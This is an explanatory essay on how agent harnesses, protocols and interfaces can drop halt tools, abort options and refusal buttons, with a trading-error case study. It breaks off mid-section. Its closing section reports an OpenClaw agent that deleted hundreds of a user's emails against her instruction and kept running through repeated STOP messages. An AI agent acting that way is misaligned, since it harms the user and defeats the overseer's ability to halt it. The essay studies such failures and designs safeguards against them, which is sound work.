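Ethiopia's investigation bureau concluded in its final report of December 2022 that repeated MCAS commands, triggered by false sensor data, caused the crash. The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed about MCAS but objected that the report gave too little attention to the crew. It believed the pilots could have recovered the aircraft by following the procedures then in place. The French investigation agency, the BEA, also criticised the crew's handling of thrust and limited use of electric trim.

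The dispute about trim concerns what the crew could have done before the cutout. After another MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a directive on how crews should respond, with a note that they could use electric trim to relieve the force on the columns before moving the switches to cutout. The thumb switch interrupted MCAS, so the Ethiopian crew could have held it for longer and cut the power only when the tail was back near its normal setting. They could also have reduced thrust, which would have made the wheel easier to turn.

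A flight the day before the Indonesian crash supports part of the American and French argument. The same aircraft had the same fault, and according to Indonesia's investigators, its crew cut off the electric trim, turned it back on, saw the problem return and cut it off again. They flew on to Jakarta using the hand wheel, so the cutout switches and the wheel could be enough. But that crew had a third pilot in the cockpit to help, and their aircraft was flying slower, with its nose trimmed less far down, than the one whose crew cut off the trim and then couldn't turn the wheel. A procedure that requires pilots to restore the trim before cutting it off also depends on them doing so while a stall warning shakes the column, and the switches don't enforce that step.

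A selective stop would have had a drawback too, because it would have taken longer to stop a fault in the other circuit. Suppose pilots had to cut off automatic trim first, watch whether the tail stopped moving, and flip the second switch only if it didn't. MCAS moved the trim by about 0.28 units per second (2.5 units in 9 seconds). If the fault were in the other circuit and ran at a similar speed, the trim would move about 0.8 units during three seconds of watching. That is considerably less than the roughly two units that the Ethiopian crew couldn't recover by hand, and automatic trim would already be off.

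When the FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, Boeing had changed MCAS to compare readings from both sensors and to act only once for each high-nose event. It had also limited how far MCAS could trim, so that pilots could always counter it with the column alone and keep control of the aircraft while they found the right switch.

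## Tool lists that are cut off before an AI agent sees them

The tools available to an AI agent can change from one request to the next, unlike the cutout switches on a Boeing 737 MAX, which are in the same place on every flight. The agent's harness assembles a list of tools and sends it with each request, and several programs can shorten that list before it reaches the model.

### From the server to the model

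A programmer registers a halt tool by adding it to the set of tools a server offers. Under the Model Context Protocol, that set may change over time, and a server may list only the tools that the caller has permission to use. If a company gives its mailing agent a login that can start mailings but not halt them, the server may leave the halt tool off the list.

The harness then requests the list, page by page if the server has split it up. The marker for the next page, called a *cursor*, is a piece of text, and under the Model Context Protocol even empty text is valid. Many programming languages treat empty text as "nothing", so a careless check ends the listing too early. The protocol's own C# library has a method that fetches every page automatically, but its Ruby library does not, so a programmer used to C# could easily lose tools in Ruby.

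Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, has lost tools this way. In a July 2026 bug report titled *MCP*, a user reported connecting a server that offered 14 tools in pages of eight, but Cursor's settings screen showed only "8 tools enabled". A Cursor staff member reproduced the problem and confirmed that Cursor never requests the second page. They suggested putting a small program between Cursor and the server to combine the pages into one, but could not promise a date for a fix.

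Once the harness has the tool lists, it may limit how many tools it passes to the agent, and it has to handle tools that share a name. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* examined 1,470 servers and found 775 tools with name collisions. Of those servers, 32 had a tool named "search". One of OpenAI's software libraries raises an error when two names collide, and Claude Code adds a prefix to tell the tools apart. A harness that did neither might keep only one of two tools named "stop".

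Harnesses limit the number of tools mainly because tool descriptions can take up a lot of the context window. *Model Context Protocol and the "too many tools" problem*, a blog post from September 2025, reports that the tools of one browser-control server took up about 22% of a 200,000-token window.

### Forty, one hundred and 128 tools

According to the same post, Cursor passed only the first 40 tools to the agent, however many servers the user had connected. In the Cursor forum thread *About limitation of the number of MCP tools*, a user with 41 tools from two servers wrote that Cursor couldn't see the last one. The user also recalled that before the limit existed, tool descriptions would fill the context window before the agent produced any output. The limit solved that problem but dropped tools without an error.

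By July 2026, Cursor's command-line version was showing an error instead. A user reported in *CLI* that it would not run because "too many MCP tools" were enabled. Staff explained that it was sending every tool description at once, which exceeded the model provider's limit, and later changed it to load descriptions only when needed. They also mentioned a separate Cursor limit but gave no number, so it is unclear whether the limit of 40 still applies.

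Google's code editor Antigravity limits each server to 100 tools, according to an undated post by a user, *Antigravity IDE Hardcoded MCP Tool Limit (100)*. When the user connected a server with about 110 tools, Antigravity rejected the whole server with an error. Google's command-line program loaded the same server.

OpenAI's programming interface accepts at most 128 tools per request. Katalon's *Invalid 'tools': array too long* (2026), a help page for a software-testing product, shows the error for a request with 129. Users can easily reach the limit. In Microsoft's survey, most servers had four tools or fewer, but GitHub's had 91 and a popular browser-control server had 29. Someone who connected both could add only eight more tools.

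A request can also contain more tools than the developer thinks. In May 2026, the user milynnus described a fault on Vapi, a platform for AI phone assistants, in *OpenAI's tool limit is ~128 per request exited*. An assistant with ten tools, plus two for handing calls to a colleague, was sending OpenAI 102 entries, and one with nine plus two was sending 83. Both totals equal the square of the number of ordinary tools, plus two. If the pattern held, an assistant with eleven ordinary tools would send 123 entries and stay under the limit of about 128, while one with twelve would send 146 and fail. The user discovered the fault when calls failed because their requests contained more than 600 entries.

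| Software | Limit | What happens above it | Error? | Date of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 40 tools in total | The model gets the first 40 | No | September 2025; current number unclear |
| Cursor | One page per server | The model gets the first page | No | July 2026; no date for a fix |
| Antigravity | 100 tools per server | The editor rejects the server | Yes | Undated |
| OpenAI's interface | 128 tools per request | OpenAI rejects the request | Yes | April and May 2026 |

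The errors are safer because the agent can't start work with an incomplete list. But somebody then has to shorten the list, so the halt tool may not stay on it. If a user disables the tools he hasn't used lately, the halt tool will probably be one of the first he disables.

### The forty-second tool

Suppose an agent connects to a calendar server with 18 tools, a customer database with 15 and a mailing server with nine, in that order. The harness passes only the first 40 of these 42 tools to the model. The mailing server's first tool starts a mailing and its last halts one. The model can therefore start mailings, but it never receives the halt tool, which is number 42.

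If the mailing server had connected first, the halt tool would have been ninth in the list. The three servers can connect in six orders, and the halt tool is cut off only in the two where the mailing server comes last. If the order varies at random, a tester who checks a single session has a two-in-three chance of finding the tool in the list. The Model Context Protocol recommends that each server list its own tools in a consistent order, but this doesn't determine the order in which the servers connect.

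The halt tool can also disappear without any change to the mailing server. If the calendar server had 16 tools last week, the total was exactly 40 and every tool fitted. When its developers then added two more, the halt tool was cut from the end of the list. The developers had no way of noticing because, as Microsoft points out, servers have no information about which models or harnesses they are working with.

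If the mailing server were too large, Antigravity would reject all of it. That is safer in this example because the agent also loses the ability to start mailings. Rejecting a whole server is more dangerous if the halt tool is on a different server from the actions it halts, because the agent could lose the halt tool and still be able to start the work.

The closest real case comes from MCProspero, a service for building agents. *The Tool Count Wall, our Data Safety Promise and the Webhook Sprint* (Claude, 2026), a blog post signed by the AI model that helped build the service, reports that MCProspero had registered 28 tools but Anthropic's chat application showed only about 23. The application dropped the rest without reporting an error. One of the 28 was "stop_agent", but the post doesn't identify the missing tools. If five were missing and each tool was equally likely to be dropped, the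 chance that "stop_agent" was among them was 5 in 28, or about 18%.

None of these reports describes an accident caused by a dropped halt tool. The danger is an inference from how software shortens the lists. Such an accident might be hard to recognise, because a log of the agent's actions would not normally include a tool the agent never received.

MCProspero's developers responded by reducing the 28 tools to 17. They merged six tools, including those that start and stop an agent, into one with an "action" parameter. They kept deletion separate so that one wrong value couldn't delete an agent. The shorter list makes the stop action less likely to be cut off, but stopping an agent now depends on the model supplying the right "action" value.

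### When the model has to search for its tools

Many harnesses now avoid these limits with *tool search*. The model starts with a search tool and perhaps a few others. When it needs another tool, it writes a query, and the software searches the remaining tools and adds the best matches to the context window. According to Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, this typically saves over 85% of the tokens that tool descriptions would otherwise take up, and each request can include up to 10,000 searchable tools. Tool search is on by default in Anthropic's software for building agents.

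Tool search can also help the model choose the right tool. Anthropic warns that models get worse at this once they have more than 30 to 50 tools to choose from. When it launched the feature, the company reported that tool search raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 79.5% to 88.1% in its own tests.

In *Your agent can't find the tool it needs*, Ng measured how often the search returns the right tool. He rebuilt one of Anthropic's two search methods, BM25, which ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Without involving a model, he ran 1,100 queries from a public benchmark against catalogues of different sizes. A search succeeded if the top five results included any of the tools the benchmark counted as correct, of which there were about 2.4 per query. The success rate was 100% with five tools, 93% with 100, 80% with 1,000 and 57% with 10,000, which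 is Anthropic's maximum.

With 1,000 tools in the catalogue, the success rate was 79% when the other tools were unrelated to the right one, but only 52% when they resembled it. Search methods that compare meanings rather than words did better, but even the best one Ng tried missed the right tool about 28% of the time with 10,000 tools.

A real agent would probably fail less often than these figures suggest. It can search again with different words, and some of the tools that Ng counted as wrong would have done the job. Claude can also now request more than the default five results. Ng did not test Anthropic's actual server or its other search method, which matches character patterns. But Ng was generous in counting any of several correct tools as a success. An agent trying to halt a mailing needs one particular tool, which may have many look-alikes because calendars, payment services and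 backup programs also have things to cancel.

Searching for a halt tool has other drawbacks. A model that has never seen the tool has to guess that it exists. The search takes an extra exchange with the server while the mailing continues, and it can time out or exceed a limit on the number of searches. A search with no matches returns an empty list rather than an error, so the model may conclude that it has no way to halt the mailing.

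According to Anthropic's guide for agent developers, a tool that an agent has found by searching stays available only until compaction removes the messages in which the agent found it. The agent then has to search for it again. An agent that loaded its halt tool in the first few minutes may therefore not have it six hours later.

### Options that the schema leaves out

A model may have every tool it needs and still be unable to choose to stop. It writes one token at a time, assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary at each step. The software can normally pick any of these tokens, but *constrained decoding* limits it to those that can still lead to an output matching a given schema.

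OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains that the software converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for what may follow what. After each token, it works out which tokens the rules allow next and sets the probability of all the others to zero. This is very useful to programs that have to read the output. Training alone got OpenAI's model to follow complicated schemas 93% of the time, and adding the constraint raised this to 100%.

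The difficulty comes when the schema omits something the model would have chosen. Suppose an agent notices wrong prices in a mailing and has to fill in a field for its next action. Without any constraint, it would choose "proceed" with probability 0.30, "retry" with 0.10 and "abort" with 0.60. But the schema lists only "proceed" and "retry". If the constraint applied to whole options, the probability of "abort" would become zero, and the software would divide each of the others by their sum:

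proceed: 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75

retry: 0.10 ÷ (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.25

An agent that would have aborted in most cases now proceeds in three out of four. Its output is valid, so the log shows an agent that usually chose to proceed, with no sign that it would otherwise have aborted.

Real systems mask token by token, so the exact numbers differ. For example, suppose the abort option is "revert", and the model writes "revert" and "retry" with the same first token, "re". That token has a probability of 0.70, the sum of the two options' probabilities, and "proceed" has 0.30. The software can't block "re", because "retry" also begins with it. At the next step, it blocks "vert", which leaves "try" as the only continuation. Because the two words share a first token, all of the probability of "revert" goes to "retry", and the agent retries 70% of the time and proceeds 30% of the time. If the model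 can read the schema, the missing abort option may also change the probabilities it assigns to the remaining options.

Adding a comment field doesn't solve the problem. The model could write "wrong prices, do not send" in it, but would still have to choose between "proceed" and "retry". The comment would have no effect unless the harness or a person acted on it in time.

An agent can also lose its stop command when its list of options is too long. OpenAI allows up to 1,000 listed values per schema and returns an error if a schema doesn't meet its requirements. If a factory's agent had 1,100 possible commands, a programmer might respond to the error by keeping only the first 1,000 in alphabetical order, which would keep "abort" but probably remove "stop".

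### Forced calls and refusals

By default, OpenAI lets the model decide whether to call a tool, but developers can require it to call at least one, force it to call a particular one, or forbid tool calls.

If the harness requires a tool call on every turn, a missing halt tool can be dangerous, because the model can't end the agent's loop with an ordinary answer and has to keep acting with its other tools until something else interrupts it. Forcing the model to call a specific tool other than the halt tool is even more restrictive, because the model then can't halt even when the halt tool is on the list.

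Another setting leaves the full list in the context window but allows the model to call only some of the tools on it. Developers use this to save money, since reusing an unchanged list is cheaper than sending a new one. If a halt tool is outside the allowed group, the model can read its description but can't call it.

OpenAI faced a similar problem when it introduced structured outputs. A schema for a maths tutor might have fields only for the steps and the final answer, which leaves no place for a refusal. A model forced to follow that schema would have to answer even a request it should refuse. OpenAI therefore returns refusals in a separate field outside the schema. The harness has to check this field, because a program that looks only for the expected answer may handle a refusal as an error and try again.

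The refusal field can't replace an abort option, because OpenAI designed it for unsafe requests. A mailing with the wrong prices is a mistake, but the model may not classify it as unsafe. OpenAI also warns that a model will try to fit the schema even when the input is unrelated, and may make up values to do so. It suggests telling the model what to return in such cases. For an agent, the equivalent is to include "abort" among the permitted actions, as researchers have done in experiments with a quit action.

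### Keeping the stop available

The simplest protection against a limit is a *reserved slot*, where the harness puts the halt tool on the list first and then fills the remaining places. In the example with 42 tools, this leaves 39 places for the other 41, so the two that drop out are ordinary tools, and someone will probably notice they are missing when they need one. The harness still has to fetch every page of every server's list, or it may not find the halt tool.

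With tool search, the equivalent is a halt tool that is always loaded. Anthropic and OpenAI both make a tool available immediately unless the developer marks it for loading on demand. Anthropic advises developers to keep their three to five most frequently used tools loaded. This saves time, but a halt tool may be the least used of all, so developers should keep it loaded anyway. Anthropic rejects a request in which every tool is marked for loading on demand, but the search tool alone satisfies that check.

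Keeping the halt tool loaded takes up very little of the context window. Anthropic estimates that 50 tools use 10,000 to 20,000 tokens. That is 200 to 400 tokens per tool, or at most 0.2% of a 200,000-token window.

A harness can also apply the fail-safe default and refuse to start when a required tool is absent. The check should cover the tool list and the settings that force or forbid tool calls. A tester can add a harmless marker tool to the end of the list to see whether that part reaches the agent. The harness should repeat the check during the session, because servers can change their lists and compaction can remove tools that the agent found earlier. It should check the server's name as well as the tool's, or it may accept a "stop" tool from a calendar server.

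If the mailing server is offline for an hour, an agent that refuses to start can't work even if it needs only the calendar. A narrower rule would remove the tool that starts mailings whenever the tool that halts them is missing, so the agent could carry on with everything else.

These measures keep the halt tool available to the model, but they don't ensure that the model uses it. If the model does call the tool, the call may fail without the model finding out. Microsoft used GPT-4.1 to review 5,983 tool results that servers had not marked as errors, and GPT-4.1 classified 3,536 of them as describing errors. The harness should therefore check whether the mailing has stopped after the model calls the halt tool.

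The overseer's stop should not depend on the tool list. Revoking the agent's login keeps it from starting anything new but doesn't stop a mailing already running on the server, so the server needs its own stop button for the overseer. The server could also send the mailing in batches of 500 and wait for the harness to confirm each one. If the overseer shuts down the harness, or the connection fails, at most 500 more messages go out. This will sometimes interrupt a mailing that had nothing wrong with it, and someone will have to restart it.

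## Menus and warnings that do not fit on the screen

Overseers also work from lists that software has shortened. An agent that can't decide something alone may ask its user a multiple-choice question, and the tools for this limit the number of choices. Anthropic's software for building agents, which has the same question tool as Claude Code, allows up to four questions at a time, each with two to four options. OpenClaw, an agent people can talk to through chat apps such as Telegram and Slack, has a similar tool. According to OpenClaw's *Ask user*, it can ask up to three questions at a time, each with two to four options.

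### Five choices for four places

Suppose the mailing agent notices during a mailing that the prices are wrong. It considers five options:

1. Correct the prices and carry on.
2. Correct the prices, carry on, and write to everyone who received the wrong ones.
3. Carry on and honour the wrong prices.
4. Pause until the sales manager has checked the price list.
5. Abort the mailing.

The model writes the menu, so it chooses which of the five options to leave out. Anthropic explains that the developer's application only presents the questions and returns the user's selections. The model's choice is unlikely to be random. If it were, abort would stay on the menu four times out of five. OpenClaw instructs the model to put its recommended option first, and a model working on a mailing will probably recommend some way of finishing it. If it then fills the remaining places in order of preference,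 abort may be left out every time. The user sees four sensible choices and can't tell that a fifth was left out.

The model could avoid this by asking two questions, one after the other. The first, "Should this mailing continue?", needs only three options: continue, pause and abort. The model has to ask what to do about the prices only if the user wants to continue.

Users can also answer in their own words. OpenClaw adds a free-text "Other" to every ordinary question and tells the model not to write one itself, so the model can use all four places for real options. Anthropic instead suggests that developers add an "Other" choice themselves, and warns them to return the text the user typed, not the word "Other". Otherwise, when a user types "abort the mailing", the model receives only "Other".

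A text box helps only if the user thinks of aborting, which is less likely when the menu doesn't list that option. An abort request typed there, like a stop typed into the chat, also works only if the model complies. Anthropic's software separately lets an application send a cancel signal while the agent is working. This is a better way for the overseer to stop the agent because it doesn't depend on what the model put on the menu.

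OpenClaw also cuts the short header above each question to 12 characters, so "Continue or stop?" becomes "Continue or". The harm is small because the full question still appears with it, but someone who reads only the headers won't see the word "stop".

How a question appears also depends on the chat app. In Telegram, Discord and Slack, OpenClaw shows buttons only when the agent asks a single question that allows a single answer. If the agent asks several questions at once or allows several answers, the user gets plain text and has to type a reply. The question tool isn't available on WhatsApp, Signal or iMessage, so the agent asks in an ordinary message. An ordinary message has room for all five options, even though it looks like a poorer interface.

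### When nobody answers

OpenClaw waits 900 seconds (15 minutes) for an answer by default, and the model can set the wait to anything from 30 seconds to an hour. If nobody answers an ordinary question in that time, the agent continues with its "best judgment", so a user who is away for half an hour may miss the chance to decide.

For most questions this is reasonable. Someone who asks an agent to sort ten thousand photos overnight doesn't want to wake up and find that it stopped to ask about folder names. OpenClaw also tells the model not to use the tool to ask whether it may proceed. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, similarly advises the model in its *ASK USER TOOL DESCRIPTION* to skip simple yes/no confirmations and use its best judgment. Unlike OpenClaw, LangChain lets the model ask the user to confirm a plan before carrying it out.

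Letting a question time out is risky when one of the possible answers is to abort, because the agent then decides for itself and may go on. A fail-safe default would halt the work if no answer came. Pressing "Skip" probably doesn't stop the agent either, because OpenClaw treats a cancelled question like one that has timed out. A user who skips the question because none of the options is acceptable may therefore let the agent choose one.

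OpenClaw handles some other requests more cautiously. When the agent needs something only a person can do, such as signing in to a website, it can use a separate "required action" request. If the user doesn't respond, work that depends on that step stays blocked. OpenClaw adds a "Stop this task" button to this request, so the model can't leave it off. A July 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Ask user* didn't include this kind of request. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, the program by default denies commands that need approval when no approval screen is available.

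| Request | What happens without an answer |
|---|---|
| OpenClaw: ordinary question | The agent continues on its best judgment, by default after 900 seconds |
| OpenClaw: required action | Work that depends on the step stays blocked |
| OpenClaw: command approval, no approval screen available | OpenClaw denies the command by default |
| Anthropic's agent software: question or approval | The agent can wait indefinitely |

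Anthropic's sample program for approvals prompts the user to type "y" or "n" and treats anything except "y" as a refusal. If the user hits the wrong key, the agent doesn't run the command, and the user can ask it to try again.

Waiting indefinitely is not always safe, because it pauses the agent but not the work it has already started. If the mailing server sends 200 messages a minute, another 3,000 people receive the wrong prices during OpenClaw's 15-minute wait, and with an indefinite wait everyone on the list does. The agent should pause the mailing before asking. An unanswered question then only delays the mailing, and the company can make up for a delay but can't take back messages it has sent.

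### Refusing without the menu

A more reliable design keeps the refusal out of the list of options altogether. Under the Model Context Protocol, a server that needs information from a user sends a form to the *client*, the program the user is working in. The form may offer a list of choices, but the reply has a separate field for what the user did with the form. Model Context Protocol allows three values in this field:

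- *Accept* means that the user submitted the form.
- *Decline* means that the user explicitly refused.
- *Cancel* means that the user dismissed the form without choosing, for instance by closing it or pressing Escape.

Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) requires the client to provide clear decline and cancel options, and requires servers to handle both. If the mailing server offers a choice between price list A and price list B, the user can still decline, even though neither option is a refusal. Because the client draws the decline and cancel buttons separately from the server's list, they remain available even if the server runs out of room for options. A form that fails to load in the browser also counts as cancelled, so a technical fault isn't treated as consent.

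The Agent Client Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to code editors and similar programs, has adopted the same three replies for questions from agents. Its second version adds a fail-safe by requiring agents to treat any reply they don't recognise as a cancellation. If an editor later introduced a "pause everything" reply, an older agent would treat it as a cancellation.

These formats ensure that the user can refuse, but refusing may not stop the work. The Model Context Protocol suggests that a server might offer alternatives after a decline and ask again later after a cancellation. The proposal behind the Agent Client Protocol's version also lists "use default" among the ways an agent might respond to a decline or a cancellation. If the default is price list A, a user who declined both lists gets list A anyway. The agent should therefore tell the user, as part of the question, what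 will happen if they decline.

To halt the work itself, the user's program can send the agent a separate cancel message. According to Agent Client Protocol, the agent should then stop its model requests and tool calls as soon as possible, and it must treat any permission it was still waiting for as not granted. But the message doesn't cover work the agent has listed as running in the background. If the mailing is on that list, it continues after the user presses cancel.

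### Who writes the refusal option

When an agent asks permission to use a tool under the Agent Client Protocol, the agent supplies the list of options. The protocol defines four kinds: allow once, allow always, reject once and reject always. In *ACP*, a feature request on Cursor's forum, a user complained that Cursor's command-line agent offered the first three but not "reject always". Users could allow every use of a tool with one click but had to reject each attempt separately. This favours permission in a long session, because a tired user can end the interruptions only by allowing the tool.

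An agent could also send a list of options with no way to refuse. Rivet's *Approvals* describes how agentOS, the company's software for running agents, can handle this. One setting automatically rejects every request by choosing "reject once" or, if that is missing, "reject always". If the list contains neither, the software reports an error, which is much better than choosing whatever is left. Operators have to turn this setting on, because agentOS allows every request by default.

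Even here, the protocol gives the user a way to cancel that the agent can't remove. The documentation for Harn, a programming language that supports the protocol, shows that a reply contains either one of the listed options or the value "cancelled". Agent Client Protocol's *Interface RequestPermissionRequest* requires a program to send that value when its user cancels the agent's current turn. A user who finds only "allow" buttons can therefore still abort the turn if the editor shows a control for it.

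The user also needs to know that the refusal worked. A bug report on Cursor's forum, also titled *ACP*, describes a test in which a program rejected a request and Cursor's agent did not report the rejection back. An editor connected to that agent can't show its user whether the refusal took effect.

### The $444 billion basket

In these examples, the option to stop may be missing from the screen. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader had a cancel button on the screen, but most of the warnings that gave reason to press it did not fit there.

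On the morning of 2 May, a public holiday in the UK, the trader wanted to sell a *basket* (a set of different stocks traded together) of European shares worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units of a share index instead of the field for the value in dollars. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so this created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) in which the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined Citigroup's London trading firm.

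The trader did check the total, but in a field that relied on an outside source of prices. That source was down, so the software multiplied the 58 million units by a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. Apart from the minus sign, that was the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value, but the trader didn't look at them.

At 8:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings but showed only 18 lines at a time, so the trader would have had to scroll to see the rest. Reading the whole list at two seconds per line would have taken almost 24 minutes. Some warnings were *soft blocks*, which a trader can dismiss. Others were *hard blocks*, which cancel the order and which the trader can't override. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises large banks and investment firms in the UK, counts 65 hard blocks among the 711 warnings,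 and the rest were soft blocks.

The pop-up had two buttons, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all". "Cancel all" would have aborted the whole basket. The trader pressed "Override soft warnings" without scrolling down, which the software allowed. A final box then showed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

The FCA traces what happened to the 349 orders:

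| What happened | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks cancelled them | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system did not accept them | 7 | $7 billion |
| They began to sell, and automatic controls suspended them | 242 | $163 billion |
| They stayed active until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The firm sold $1.4 billion of shares on exchanges in 13 countries. That was 0.3% of the basket, but 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% within five minutes, and the firm lost $48 million.

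### Fourteen minutes to cancel

The trader had chosen a method that divides each order into small pieces and sells them over the rest of the day. Traders use it to avoid moving prices, but here it also left time to cancel. If the system had offered all the shares at once, a cancellation 14 minutes later would have prevented far fewer sales.

Two other teams could have noticed the mistake before the trader did. The desk that normally watched these orders was on leave and had handed its duties to another desk eight minutes before the pop-up. That desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and passed none of them on. It was busy with clients who wanted to know why the market was falling, and was calling other desks and checking the news to find out. The second team's monitoring software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed about the remaining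 eight at 9:31, after the trader had cancelled, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

At 9:07, while checking a colleague's work in another program, the trader happened to see that the desk's position was far from what it should have been and changing quickly. They went back to the order screen, found the mistake, and cancelled the basket at 9:10:30 "after several attempts". The FCA doesn't explain why the first attempts failed. The firm sold an average of about $100 million of shares a minute over the whole episode, so at an even pace it would have sold about $350 million in the three and a half minutes between the trader noticing the problem and cancelling the basket. Trading firms must have an emergency function that immediately cancels all their unexecuted orders, but the FCA doesn't mention anyone using it.

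### The pop-up and the missing limit

Both regulators criticised the pop-up for mixing hard and soft blocks in one list, displaying too little of that list, and letting traders dismiss all the soft blocks with one click. The most useful warning, at the very bottom, was a soft block for baskets worth more than $100 million. This basket was 4,440 times that limit. Moving the warning to the top of the list would have helped less than one might think, because it depended on the same missing price data. The PRA found that it gave no figure, only a message that the software couldn't determine the basket's value.

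A shorter pop-up also probably wouldn't have been enough. The final confirmation box was short and gave the correct total for the remaining orders, but the trader clicked "OK" even though that total was more than 3,000 times the intended trade. By then they had checked one figure and found what they expected. People who click through such boxes many times a day may also stop reading them, just as drivers who tap an ignition button every day keep tapping it in an emergency.

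A hard limit on the value of the whole basket would have stopped the trade regardless of what the trader read. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had one since May 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the trade, but the London desk had none. The FCA concluded that this limit would have cancelled every order before any reached the market. So would another limit, which blocked orders too large relative to a stock's usual daily trading. The firm applied it to orders sent directly to exchanges but not to those sent through its trading algorithms.

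The firm had also set some of its existing limits too high. Its hard block for individual orders was $2 billion, which it lowered to $250 million three days after the incident. With the lower limit, the 291 orders that got past the hard blocks could have totaled at most about $73 billion (291 × $250 million) instead of $196 billion. Another control suspended sales of a stock once its price moved by 15%. The firm had raised that threshold from 5% when markets became volatile in March 2020, and didn't review it until after the incident.

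The missing basket limit therefore matters more than the pop-up. The limit would have prevented any sale even if the trader had dismissed all 711 warnings, while a better pop-up would still have depended on the trader reading it. But a limit has to be high enough to allow ordinary business, so only a warning that someone reads can catch errors that fall below it. For example, a mistaken basket of $3 billion, about fifty times what the trader intended, would pass under the $4 billion limit that London adopted on 13 May 2022.

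Two further changes would have helped. The software could have treated the missing price as a hard block, which is the fail-safe default for a missing signal. It could also have cancelled the whole basket when 58 of its orders broke a hard limit, instead of removing the worst orders and letting the rest proceed, since so many violations suggest a problem with the basket as a whole. The drawback of cancelling everything is that one bad order would sometimes hold up a good basket, and the trader would have to re-enter the basket.

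The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, for a total of about £61.6 million. Both amounts include a 30% discount for settling. The PRA's fine covers four years of failings, during which the PRA repeatedly warned the firm about its trading controls. The PRA also found that the firm tested each system separately but never followed an order through all of them.

An agent that asks for approval of many actions at once can create the same problem. If it asks to delete 700 files and the prompt has room for 18 names, a user who approves will have seen less than 3% of the list. The harness should put the total at the top, keep the refuse button visible on the smallest screen an overseer uses, and set a maximum number of actions that no approval can override. To delete all 700 files, the user would first have to raise that maximum outside the conversation with the agent.

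## The OpenClaw inbox deletion of February 2026

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was running OpenClaw on her Mac mini. She told the agent, whose question menus the previous section described, to show her what it would delete before it deleted anything. It began deleting her email without her approval, and she couldn't stop it from her phone.

### What Yue reported

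The first-hand evidence is Yue's posts and screenshots, which the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) reproduced on 23 February. She had asked OpenClaw to check another inbox and "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to". In a reply that PC Gamer quotes, she said the same routine had worked for weeks on what she called her toy inbox. Her real inbox was much larger. She wrote that its size triggered compaction, and that the agent lost her instruction in the process.

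The screenshots show that at 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. She then sent "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. Meanwhile, the agent kept running commands. A comment in one command described a "nuclear option", which was to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its keep list. Another comment read "Keep looping until we clear everything old".

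Yue then ran to the Mac mini. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* quotes her telling the agent afterwards that it hadn't stopped until she killed all the processes on the machine. The agent replied that it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails.

Other people supplied much of the explanation that circulated later. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports commenters' view that an instruction given only in the chat would almost certainly be forgotten eventually. A user on X told Yue that the single word "stop" would have worked. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an entry in an AI incident database, includes an AI-generated summary stating that the agent "ignored her commands". That goes beyond the evidence, because the model may not have received her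 messages until it was too late. PC Gamer raised the possibility that none of it was real. Outsiders can't check Yue's account without the agent's log, but it fits what is known about compaction and OpenClaw's code.

The agent's own account is weak evidence against Yue's theory that compaction had removed her instruction. When she asked whether it remembered the instruction, it answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." But her question repeated the instruction, so the model could have agreed with her even if the instruction had been missing from its context window during the deletions.

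### How compaction can turn a limit into permission

Yue's request combined a task (sort the inbox) with a condition (wait for approval). If compaction had removed both, the agent would have had nothing to do. Losing only the condition is more dangerous, because it leaves the agent with more permission than the user gave. The keep list in the agent's commands suggests that it still had some version of the sorting task.

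Yue's weeks of successful trials couldn't have shown whether her instruction would survive compaction, because the test inbox was too small to trigger it. Suppose an email takes up 500 tokens on average and the context window holds 200,000. A test inbox of 100 emails uses 50,000 tokens, so the harness never has to compact anything. An inbox of 2,000 emails would need a million. A useful trial would have deliberately filled the window with disposable copies of emails.

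OpenClaw's *Changelog* (2026) also lists a repair, in release 2026.2.21, of a fault that had stopped the program from loading a "compaction safeguard" in the version people used. Nothing connects that fault to Yue's case, and even a working safeguard might not have preserved her instruction.

After the deletions, the agent wrote her rule into a file called MEMORY.md, whose contents survive compaction. This is better than leaving the rule in the chat, but it still works only if the model follows it. Commenters also suggested a larger context window, which would delay compaction but not prevent it if the inbox were large enough, and a second OpenClaw to monitor the first. The second agent would need to keep the instruction in its own context window and have a working stop.

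A restriction outside the model would have been more reliable. If Yue had given OpenClaw a login that could read mail but not change it, the agent could have suggested deletions but would have received an error when it tried to carry them out. After approving the list, she would have had to grant wider access or delete the emails herself, which seems a minor inconvenience for a one-off clear-out of a personal inbox.

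### Why "STOP OPENCLAW" did not stop OpenClaw

The lost instruction explains why the deletions began, but not why three messages failed to stop them. When a user types a message into a chat, the harness can recognise it as a command and halt the agent directly, pass it to the model as text, or queue it until the agent has finished what it is doing.

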